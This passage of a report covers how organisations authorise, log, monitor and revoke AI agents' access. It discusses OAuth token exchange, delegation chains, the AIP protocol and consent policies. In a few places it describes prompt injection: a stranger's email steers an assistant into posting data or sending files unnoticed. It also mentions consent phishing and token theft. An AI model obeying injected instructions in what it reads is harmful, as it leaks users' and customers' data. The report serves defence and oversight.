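The second row comes from *Bounded Agents* (2026), which simulated a person's approval for some of the blocked actions. Flowsh's losses are measured against a permissive sandbox that prompts the user whenever it can't guarantee safety, but Flowsh users had to answer 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task in the office-style tests and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but the two from 2026 suggest a loss closer to ten points than to FIDES's 34. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement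 for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed multi-agent systems without running a language model and found that denser ones lost less usefulness.

An average also hides how much the loss varies between tools. The support assistant needs a model to understand complaints and to write titles and summaries. Its rules can allow all of that while fixing the project and the channel, so it would lose very little. A tool told to "deal with my inbox" would lose much more, because other people's messages are supposed to determine what it does. Its owner has to choose between answering more questions and letting strangers' text influence some of the tool's actions.

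## Recording which person and which agent stood behind an action

When a harmful call gets past these checks, someone has to trace its source. Suppose a ticket containing salary details appears in the tracker under the manager's name. The manager may have written it, the assistant may have written it for the manager, or a thief may have used a stolen token. If the tracker recorded only the manager's name, an investigator can't tell which happened.

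*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard, distinguishes two ways for software to act for a person. In impersonation, the software's token identifies only the person, so the service can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the person. Many ordinary OAuth tokens fall between the two, because they identify the person but also carry the software's client identifier, which a service may or may not log.

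### What two platforms log

Google's domain-wide delegation is impersonation in this sense, despite its name. Glean, which makes an AI tool for searching company documents, says that its service account has to act as a Workspace user and that Google logs that user as the actor. Each document the tool exports appears as a download by that user, and thousands can appear within a short time. An administrator could easily mistake this for an employee copying files before leaving the company. Someone who stole the service account's credentials might leave similar entries.

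Google logs the user and the software in separate fields. Google's *Drive log events* defines "Actor" as the email address of the user who performed the action. Google also provides `originating_app_id`, which an investigator can use to look up the application's name. Microsoft, whose security product can import these logs, lists another field that shows whether an application was impersonating a user. Google has also begun to name its own AI in Gmail's log. According to a Google announcement reposted by Devicebase, when Gemini reads a message for a user, the entry will list the application as "Gemini or Gemini for Workspace".

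Microsoft's newer logs come closer to delegation. If the assistant exported a file from Google Drive as the manager, and in a second setup sent a message through Microsoft Exchange for the manager, the entries would include these fields:

| | Google Drive, impersonation | Microsoft Exchange, delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | `Actor`: the manager's address | `UserId`: the manager's address |
| Software | `originating_app_id`: the application's project | `AgentId`: the assistant's own identifier |
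| Action | Download | Send |

A log entry that names both the user and the agent may still not contain everything an investigator needs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had a test agent send an email titled "Here is your invoice" to an outside address in May 2026. The Exchange entry named the agent and the user, but its network address belonged to Microsoft. Graeber found the real address and the token's scopes in a second log, and the agent's display name in a third. No field explicitly recorded that the agent was acting for the user. Graeber had to infer this from a combination of two values, after running each kind of sign-in to see what the logs recorded. The agent also kept no copy in the user's sent folder, so the user could not have found the email there.

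In another of Graeber's tests, an agent added a new password to an application it should not have changed, and Entra's audit log labelled the agent "notAgentic". Microsoft tells administrators to find agents' actions by looking for any other value in that field, so a search that followed this advice would have missed the password change. Graeber attributes the error to the product still being in public preview.

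### Accounts for agents

In 2025, Microsoft launched Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in an organisation's directory. A "blueprint" is the template for a type of agent, and each agent created from it has a separate identity. An agent can also have a full user account, which is useful if colleagues message it in Teams as they would a person. Okta also announced a similar product in 2025, called Okta for AI Agents.

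Giving an agent its own account identifies the agent in the log but can leave out the person behind it. Jones and colleagues note that software acting on its own behalf is neither impersonating anyone nor acting under delegation. For example, if the support assistant has its own Jira account, Jira's log will show a ticket by "support-assistant" without the manager's name. To find out who is responsible, the investigator has to look up who set up the assistant.

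Most organisations don't yet treat agents as independent identities. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 per cent do, while 45.6 per cent run agents on shared API keys, which can't distinguish one agent from another. Organisations that adopt agent accounts also have to update their monitoring. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognise the new labels for agents.

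### A token that names both

Token exchange lets a client trade one token for another that can identify both the person and the agent. Suppose the employer's authorization server issues tokens for the tracker, and the assistant already has a token that represents the manager.

1. The assistant sends that token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, along with an `actor_token` that establishes its own identity. It also names the tracker and the scope it wants.
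2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this manager. The manager's token may help by including a `may_act` entry, which names a permitted actor.
3. The server issues a new token for the tracker.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tracker.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.create",
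  "exp": 1796086800,
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the intended recipient, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. `sub` identifies the subject, the manager, and `act` identifies the actor, the assistant. If the assistant sends no `actor_token`, the exchange can only produce impersonation. Even if it sends one, the server decides whether to name the actor in the token, so a company can support the standard and still have logs that show only the manager.

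Now suppose the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, which searches the tracker for duplicate tickets. That agent exchanges the token it received, and the server nests one actor inside the other:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "duplicate-finder",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the agent making the current call, and the inner entry identifies the agent that handed it the work. A third agent would add another layer.

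The tracker can log the whole chain of actors, but under the standard it may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a call. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". This limits what an employer can enforce at the tracker. If the employer distrusts the duplicate finder's maker, the tracker can refuse calls from that agent, but once another agent has taken over, it can't refuse a call because of the duplicate finder's earlier involvement. To stop the handover, the authorization server would have to refuse the exchange.

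The chain is also only as trustworthy as that server, which writes every entry. None of the agents signs its own.

### Passing on only part of the access

The duplicate finder needs to read tickets in one project but does not need the assistant's access to mail. Attenuation is the rule that each agent may pass on only part of the access it holds.

With token exchange, an agent asks the issuer for a narrower token. The standard allows the server to narrow a token at each step but doesn't require it, so the result depends on the server's policy. A careless request can also give the agent more access than it needs, because every scope applies at every service the request names. Two scopes at two services give four combinations, even if the job needs only two. Cancelling the manager's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens the server has issued from it, which is a good reason to keep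 them short-lived. One token in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a code that nobody can compute without the key. The service makes the first code with its secret key. Each holder who adds a restriction then uses the current code as the key for the next one:

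```
code_0 = HMAC(secret_key, token_identifier)
code_1 = HMAC(code_0, "project = SUPPORT")
code_2 = HMAC(code_1, "time < 02:00")
```

The assistant passes on only the list of restrictions and the last code. The duplicate finder can add a restriction but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier code, which it can't work out from the last one. When the tracker receives the token, it recomputes the chain from the secret key and checks that the call satisfies every restriction.

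The main weakness of macaroons, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), is that any service that can check one must hold the secret key, so it could also forge one. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with a public key that cannot create one. Holders add restrictions as blocks written in Datalog, a small logic language that can express conditions on tools, amounts and times.

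| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | The issuer | Any holder | Any holder |
| What a service needs to check it | The issuer's public key or a call to the issuer | The secret key | The issuer's public key |
| Does the issuer learn of the handover? | Yes | No | No |

Restrictions added by the token holder suit agents that delegate many small jobs or work across companies with no shared authorization server, but they make central records harder to keep. The authorization server can log every handover in token exchange, whereas with the other two methods the delegation chain may survive only in the token. An investigator then depends on the receiving service having kept a copy or a summary.

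### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, is meant to make the token itself the record. It uses an ordinary signed token for a single call. For a chain of agents, it uses Biscuit and adds rules about what each block must contain.

In Prakash's example, a person asks for research on a topic. The person's system signs the first block of a token, which permits searching and email, sets a budget of $5, allows at most three handovers and expires after 30 minutes. A coordinating agent adds a block that passes the job to a specialist, permits only searching and cuts the budget to $1. The coordinating agent must also give a reason, such as "research query: climate policy trends". The specialist sends the token with its call, and the search server checks every signature and restriction. Afterwards the specialist can add a final block with the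 cost and a hash of the result.

An earlier agent's restrictions still apply at the end of the chain. Each agent also signs the block it adds, which gives an investigator stronger evidence than a list of names from one authorization server.

The checks take very little time. A token with five handovers was under 2.5 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to jobs that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so the figures leave out real network conditions. Even so, speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the models take so much longer than the signatures.

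The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and a signature check should give the same answer every time. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The two they missed were passing a job on too many times and giving an empty reason, both of which break rules that AIP introduced. Prakash leaves a comparison with a real OAuth system to future work.

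Some fields also guarantee less than they might appear to. The token states a budget ceiling but doesn't add up spending across calls, so the surrounding software has to do that. The final block is only the agent's own account of its work unless someone else countersigns it. The reason field can't be blank, but the server doesn't check whether the reason is true. There is no working system for cancelling a token early, and Prakash instead relies on tokens expiring within an hour.

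For the support assistant, the hardest part would be getting services to accept the format. An MCP server could check AIP tokens on incoming calls, but if it then called Jira with an ordinary OAuth token, Jira's log would contain none of the chain.

### Whether OAuth is limited to one consent and one hop

Prakash, Otsuka and colleagues, and Ibrahim and Li all argue that OAuth fits agents poorly. In their view, it works when one person approves one application, but works poorly when agents pass work to other agents or need approval while the user is away. Ibrahim and Li add that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens.

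This describes the core 2012 standard fairly well, but Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that later extensions already cover much of the need, and that many new proposals reinvent them. Contributors to their draft include people from Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI.

The reply is right about the number of hops. Nested actors record the original chain when the server includes them, although Prakash writes that token exchange leaves no such record. A further extension covers services with different authorization servers. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents it to the other server. The two servers must already trust each other, which a small connector vendor may find hard to arrange. This is easier when an employer's identity provider vouches for the user to both sides.

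The claim about consent is partly right. Refresh tokens already let software work long after the user has left. For new approvals, the extension CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) has the authorization server send a request to the user's phone, so the user doesn't need to be at the browser. But Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task, and that this case may need further design work. Otsuka and colleagues object that such approvals can't keep pace with autonomous agents. That is true, but a different protocol wouldn't give the manager more time to read the approval requests.

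Deployment is only part of the remaining gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the actor entry has no consistent form across the different kinds of token, so two services can both follow the standards and still describe the same handover differently. McGuinness says that systems end up guessing at delegation from context or from the client's identifier, much as Graeber had to do with Microsoft's logs. OAuth also lacks a way for a holder to narrow its own token offline.

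Several IETF drafts from 2026 try to fill these gaps. Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, proposes standard fields for the agent, its task and the chain of delegation. Kumar (2026) sets rules for narrowing access through token exchange, and IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines delegation over several hops with evidence of the user's consent. These drafts, like McGuinness's, are individual proposals, which anyone may submit. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and continued it under a new name, so it is now the group's work, though not yet a standard.

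OAuth can represent a chain of agents. A company could mostly record which person and which agents stood behind an action by using token exchange, giving each agent its own identity and keeping the actor entry in its logs. Few organisations give agents identities, which suggests that few have tried this.

### What a complete record can establish

Kasselman and colleagues say an audit record must include at least the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action and the decision. It must also include the time, an identifier that links related events, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. Tampering with the records must be detectable.

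With such a record, someone investigating the salary ticket could establish that the manager had delegated to the assistant, that the assistant made the call itself, and that its permission was valid at the time. The record would also show whether a second agent was involved. The investigator could then decide which grant to withdraw and which other actions to examine.

A record that lists the manager, the assistant and the permission used doesn't prove that the manager wanted the ticket. A customer's fault report and a stranger's hidden instruction can lead the assistant to make the same call, and the record would list the same details, accurately, in both cases. It would also look the same if a thief took over the manager's session with the assistant and typed a request.

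Otsuka and colleagues call this missing piece "semantic intent verification" and list it among the problems no current technology solves. Other evidence can help an investigator narrow the question. If the company keeps the text the model read before each call, the stranger's instruction may be there. If the manager signed the wording of the task, as in PAuth, the investigator can compare it with the call. But the support assistant's standing instruction is to open a ticket for each new customer email, and a ticket prompted by a stranger's email can fit that wording exactly.

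## How organisations approve, monitor and withdraw grants

Employers can set rules on which apps staff may connect, monitor what those apps do and withdraw their access. But they can't withdraw a grant they don't know about, and the Vercel employee who connected Context.ai's product apparently didn't need anyone's permission. The controls differ between platforms, and some of the defaults have changed since mid-2025.

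### Who approves an app

Under user consent, an employee can grant a tool access without an administrator's approval. If administrator consent is required, the tool gets no access until an administrator approves it for all or part of the organisation. An administrator can also keep an allowlist, and the platform then blocks any app that isn't on it.

By default, Google Workspace lets employees connect any app that no administrator has made a decision about, including AI tools. Google calls these apps "unconfigured". Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes unconfigured apps as blocked by default, but it covers requests that employees can make only after an administrator has restricted those apps.

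An administrator can mark each app as trusted, limited, blocked or restricted to specific Google data. The last option suits the support assistant because the administrator chooses which scopes it may request, and could allow `gmail.readonly` but not `gmail.send`. Administrators can also restrict a whole service or only its high-risk scopes. For Gmail, the high-risk scopes include even `gmail.metadata`. Restricting only Drive's high-risk scopes leaves `drive.file` available, so staff could still pick individual files for an AI tool to read.

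Since August 2025, employees blocked from using an app can ask an administrator to approve it, according to Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025). The administrator's decision applies to a whole organisational unit, such as a department, so one employee's request can lead to access for everyone in that unit.

Microsoft has moved away from user consent in three steps. In mid-2025 it began requiring an administrator's approval for outside apps that read files and sites. It extended this requirement to mail and Teams content in October and November (*Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*), and to eight permissions for contacts, people and tasks in June and July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). These rules apply to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new ones.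 They override the usual defaults for individual permissions, so an employee there can no longer approve `Chat.Read` without an administrator.

Neither the June additions nor the longer list in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* includes `Mail.Send` or `Files.Read`, which covers an employee's own files. Under the managed policy, an employee could still give an AI tool both permissions without asking anyone, and an injected instruction could then make the tool email those files to a stranger.

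The new rules also don't affect existing consents. If an employee connected an AI tool to their mailbox in 2024, the tool can still read the mail unless somebody removes its access. Google is stricter. When an administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of every app the administrator hasn't marked as trusted.

Microsoft recommends letting users approve selected permissions for apps from verified publishers. Verification confirms a publisher's identity, but an honest publisher can still lose its customers' tokens. A baseline from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is stricter. It allows only administrators to consent to third-party apps, according to Maester's *Default Authorization Settings*.

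Slack lets members install apps unless a workspace owner turns on app approval. The owner can then approve or restrict particular apps, and members have to request the rest. A Slack bot token belongs to the app, so it keeps working after the employee who installed the app leaves the company.

### Google's separate route for AI agents

In November 2026, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of MCP servers for eight Workspace products, with built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes new terms requiring any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to use these servers from 1 February 2027. *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP* (Lane, 2026) reports the same requirement.

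According to Smith, the Gmail server can search and read mail, create drafts and apply labels, but it can't send, reply or forward without special partner access. The support assistant needs only the reading tools, so this restriction wouldn't affect it. An assistant that answers customers by email would need partner access or a person to send its drafts.

The new terms bind developers but not someone who steals a token. If the stolen token carries `gmail.modify`, the thief could try to send mail by calling the older Gmail interface. The MCP server's limits would not prevent this unless Google also rejected such calls or issued narrower tokens.

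### Cross App Access

Allowlists still leave each employee to complete a separate OAuth consent for every service. Cross App Access moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, which already signs staff in to both the AI tool and the target service. MCP's version is called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. For the tracker, it would work like this:

1. The manager signs in to the AI tool through the employer's identity provider, and the tool receives an ID token.
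2. The tool sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests an assertion for the tracker. This is a form of token exchange.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy on whether this tool may act for this person at the tracker, and with which scopes. If the policy allows it, the identity provider signs a short-lived assertion.
4. The tool sends the assertion to the tracker's authorization server and proves its own identity.
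5. That server checks the signature, the intended recipient and the client, finds the manager's tracker account and issues an access token.

The decoded assertion might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "manager-4471",
  "aud": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "support-assistant",
  "scope": "tickets.create",
  "exp": 1796086800
}
```

The manager never sees a consent screen from the tracker. The employer gets a central record of which tools obtained access for whom, and can stop all of them by changing one policy. The tool calls the tracker directly, using a token the tracker issued, so the calls don't appear in the identity provider's records.

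In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the MCP extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft, Okta and a growing number of MCP servers were adopting it. In September, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* described support for the assertion in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. The method works only if the tool, the identity provider and the target service all support it.

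Many grants stay outside it:

- grants that employees made earlier, whose refresh tokens keep working until somebody revokes them;
- API keys and personal access tokens;
- application permissions and domain-wide delegation, which don't need the user to sign in;
- personal AI accounts, because the employee doesn't sign in to them through the employer;
- the second token that an MCP server may hold for a service behind it.

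Central approval can also connect people to more systems than they need. Carleton describes employees finding their servers already connected at first login. Someone who signs in only to draft a letter could then have a tool that can read and write mail, tickets and chats. This would restore the nine data paths that the support assistant's narrow grants had cut to two. An administrator can avoid this by assigning servers to particular groups and limiting their scopes.

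### Personal AI accounts at work

An employee can also connect a private AI subscription to a work mailbox. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists several ways personal agents reach company systems. What the employer can see depends on the credential and is inferred in the right-hand column.

| How the personal agent gets in | What the employer can see |
|---|---|
| OAuth consent from a work account | The app and its scopes |
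| A work password saved in the agent's browser | What looks like the employee signing in |
| An API key or personal access token | Use of that key, if the service logs it |
| An agent on the employee's laptop | Whatever the company's device monitoring records |

When a personal agent connects through OAuth, its client has an identifier that an administrator can find and block. The Hacker News's claim that a company can't register a personal agent is therefore too strong for agents that connect this way. Under Google's default, an employee can approve an agent's access just by clicking "Allow". The article describes this click as the whole process wherever the employer permits user consent, but Microsoft's managed policy now stops employees from approving access to mail that way.

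Administrators of company Google accounts can see a list of the apps that have accessed company data, how many people use each one and which scopes it requested. New entries typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear. The list doesn't show what happened to the data afterwards, such as whether the AI vendor kept a copy or whether the employee's other connectors passed it on. If a vendor uses the same client identifier for personal and business plans, administrators can't tell the plans apart in the list, and approving the company's subscription would also allow employees' private ones.

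Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced a dashboard that brings the AI settings together for customers on the Enterprise Standard and Plus plans. When it launched in May, the dashboard reported usage of Google's own AI features, and Google described integrations with other companies' AI apps as planned. The dashboard was therefore of little use at first for finding an employee's private AI assistant.

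When the employee leaves, closing the work account should end the agent's access through it. But the private AI account may still hold months of customer mail, and the employer has no administrator rights there.

### Signs of misuse

An employer can compare an app's current behaviour with its past behaviour, even when malicious queries look like ordinary integration traffic, as they did in the Salesforce thefts. Microsoft's Defender security product now alerts employers when a Salesforce app connects from a new network address, reads a new type of record or calls a new endpoint. Defender also lists apps that nobody has used for 90 days or more and gives each app a risk score from 0 to 100.

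Each of these signals can also have an innocent cause in the support assistant's case.

| Signal | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New network address | A thief is using a copied token | The vendor has moved its servers |
| Unusual volume | Somebody is exporting the mailbox | An outage has brought ten times the usual mail |
| New type of data | A thief is exploring the account | The model has picked a tool it rarely needs |
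| Long disuse | Nobody remembers the grant | The workflow runs once a year |

A new network address is the best of these signs for detecting a stolen token, and requests from outside Gainsight's servers alerted Salesforce to that theft. The address will not look new if the intruder works from inside the vendor's own systems. Published lists of suspicious addresses can also be wrong. Microsoft removed two addresses from its list after learning they belonged to a researcher.

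Monitoring how many messages are read works well for detecting a thief who copies data quickly. The assistant normally reads 40 messages a day, so copying the support mailbox's 20,000 messages overnight would stand out immediately. If the alarm went off only above 80 a day, a thief could copy 40 a day unnoticed, but would need 500 days to copy the whole mailbox. The four token thefts were all much faster than that.

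A fixed program calls the same few endpoints for years, so a call to a new one is suspicious. An alert for new endpoints raises more false alarms with a general-purpose assistant, which is supposed to do new things when users ask. Narrow grants help with monitoring too, because the support assistant has only a few kinds of call to make and any other call deserves attention.

If a grant is unused, that is a reason to remove it before anyone steals it. But a scheduled assistant keeps checking for mail even if the team stopped reading its summaries a year ago, so its grant never counts as unused. Only someone who knows the team's work can tell that nobody needs the assistant, which is a good reason to name an owner for each grant and ask them every few months whether it is still needed.

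None of these signals would catch a single injected instruction. If a stranger's email makes the assistant post one customer's details in its usual channel, the address, volume and type of call all look normal. Microsoft, which sells the product, also gives no figures for how many attacks its alerts catch or how often they are false.

### What each kind of withdrawal does

"Cutting off" the assistant can mean several different things, and some of them do nothing to it.

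| Action | Effect on the support assistant |
|---|---|
| End the manager's browser session | Usually none, because the assistant doesn't use that session |
| Change the manager's password | Depends on the provider, the scope and the type of client |
| Revoke the refresh token | The assistant can't renew its access with that token |
| Delete the grant | The assistant needs consent again |
| Block the app | The assistant can't obtain a new grant |

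RFC 7009, the IETF's 2013 standard for token revocation, covers only the withdrawal of grants. The client sends the token to the authorization server, and a confidential client also authenticates itself. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, then cancels the token. If the token is a refresh token and the server can cancel access tokens, it should also cancel those issued under the same grant.

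This is designed for a vendor whose user clicks "disconnect". The employer doesn't hold the token or the vendor's secret, so it has to use the platform's own controls. Those controls sometimes combine actions that the table lists separately. For example, Google's revocation service revokes the token and also removes the permission behind it, and Microsoft's command for revoking a user's sign-in sessions also cancels the user's refresh tokens.

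Revoking an app's tokens doesn't stop an employee from connecting the app again. Trelica's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* notes that Trelica's product can revoke tokens but can't block apps, and directs administrators to Google's console to block them. To withdraw domain-wide delegation, an administrator has to remove the client from the delegation list.

### Whether a password change is enough

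Not every OAuth token survives a password reset, according to the platforms' documentation. Google cancels a refresh token when the user changes their password if the token includes Gmail scopes, but a token for Drive or Calendar alone keeps working. When Google introduced the rule in 2016, it exempted apps installed through its marketplace. *The modern attack chain*, a sponsored article published by Help Net Security in September 2026, repeats the common, broader warning that OAuth tokens survive password resets and don't expire.

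Under Microsoft's rules, changing a password cancels the refresh tokens of public clients the user signed in to with that password, but not those of confidential clients. The support assistant is a confidential client, since it runs on its vendor's servers and has its own secret, so a password change would probably end its access to a Gmail mailbox but not to an Outlook one.

Refresh tokens can expire, but a tool in constant use can usually keep its access. Google cancels refresh tokens that go unused for six months. Microsoft's usually last 90 days, but the app receives a new one at each renewal, so an assistant that runs every few minutes can continue indefinitely. Slack's tokens don't expire unless the developer has turned on rotation.

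Changing a password may not disconnect an attacker who gained access through an OAuth grant. The FBI's public warning *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (1 September 2026) describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The attacker poses as an official, a journalist or an event planner and sends a link that appears to lead to a shared file or an identity check. The link opens a genuine consent screen from a provider such as Google or Microsoft. If the victim clicks "Allow", the attacker's app can read and send their mail without their password or second factor.

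The FBI says the victim can end this access only by removing the app in their security settings. Google's rule for Gmail scopes is an exception, but removing the app works whichever scopes it holds. The warning concerns personal accounts. On a work account, requiring an administrator's approval would stop the attack at the consent screen, unless the victim is an administrator or the app asks only for permissions that staff can still approve.

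Such a policy doesn't cover every token theft. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned in May about a subscription kit, sold mainly on Telegram, that lets less skilled attackers capture tokens and bypass second-factor checks.

### The delay before access ends

An access token may keep working after an administrator revokes the refresh token. A service that looks up each token can refuse it at once, but one that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. If tokens last an hour and the administrator withdraws access at a random moment, the token will keep working for an average of 30 minutes and a maximum of 60.

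Shared signals can end an app's access before its token expires. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, completed a set of standards in 2025 for sending security events between companies. If the employer disables the manager's account, its identity provider can send the tracker a signed message that the manager's sessions are no longer valid. The tracker can then refuse the assistant's next call. The standards define the message but leave the response to the tracker, which may end only the manager's browser sessions and let connected apps continue.

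Microsoft uses a similar method, continuous access evaluation, between Entra and some of its own services. Entra notifies these services of events such as a disabled account almost immediately, although Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Because the services can reject a token before it expires, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. This is convenient for users, but if an event doesn't trigger a notification, a stolen token could work for much longer than an ordinary token would.

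### NIST and OWASP guidance

Official guidance on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth, to identifying and authorizing AI agents. NIST asked companies for comments on the paper. It sets no requirements, so employers can't use it as a checklist.

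OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives more specific advice. Its December 2025 list for agentic applications ranks identity and privilege abuse third and recommends short-lived permissions limited to a task. Its 2025 list for non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys, ranks improper offboarding first. This is the failure to remove credentials that nobody needs any more, such as Klue's abandoned prototype credential. Both lists reflect expert judgement about priorities, and neither measures how much following the advice reduces a company's risk.

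### Central approval and the ways around it

Requiring an administrator's approval would have stopped the Vercel employee from connecting Context.ai without review and given someone the chance to ask why a document tool needed every permission. But a reviewer can't predict whether a vendor will lose its tokens. Many customers of Drift, which did lose its tokens, were security companies that presumably took more care than most.

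The usual objection to refusing grants is that employees who can't connect a tool openly will find another way. The Hacker News assumes that personal agents will reach company systems with or without employers' approval, and recommends making safe use possible rather than trying to block them. The routes it lists are concerning. An employee who is refused a grant and saves a work password in an agent's browser gives the agent everything that OAuth was designed to withhold, and the employer sees only a normal sign-in.

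Whether banning OAuth grants reduces risk depends partly on how many refused employees use saved passwords instead, and The Hacker News gives no figure. If a saved password is three times as dangerous as the OAuth grant it replaces, a ban makes things worse only if more than a third of refused employees use one. Employers can lower that share by offering an approved tool and answering requests quickly. They can also make saved passwords less useful by requiring a second factor that an agent can't supply.

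Central approval is most justified for the broadest permissions, such as reading a whole mailbox, because one mistake there exposes the most data. For an app that can open only the files an employee picks, an administrator's review adds little protection and gives the employee a reason to bypass it.
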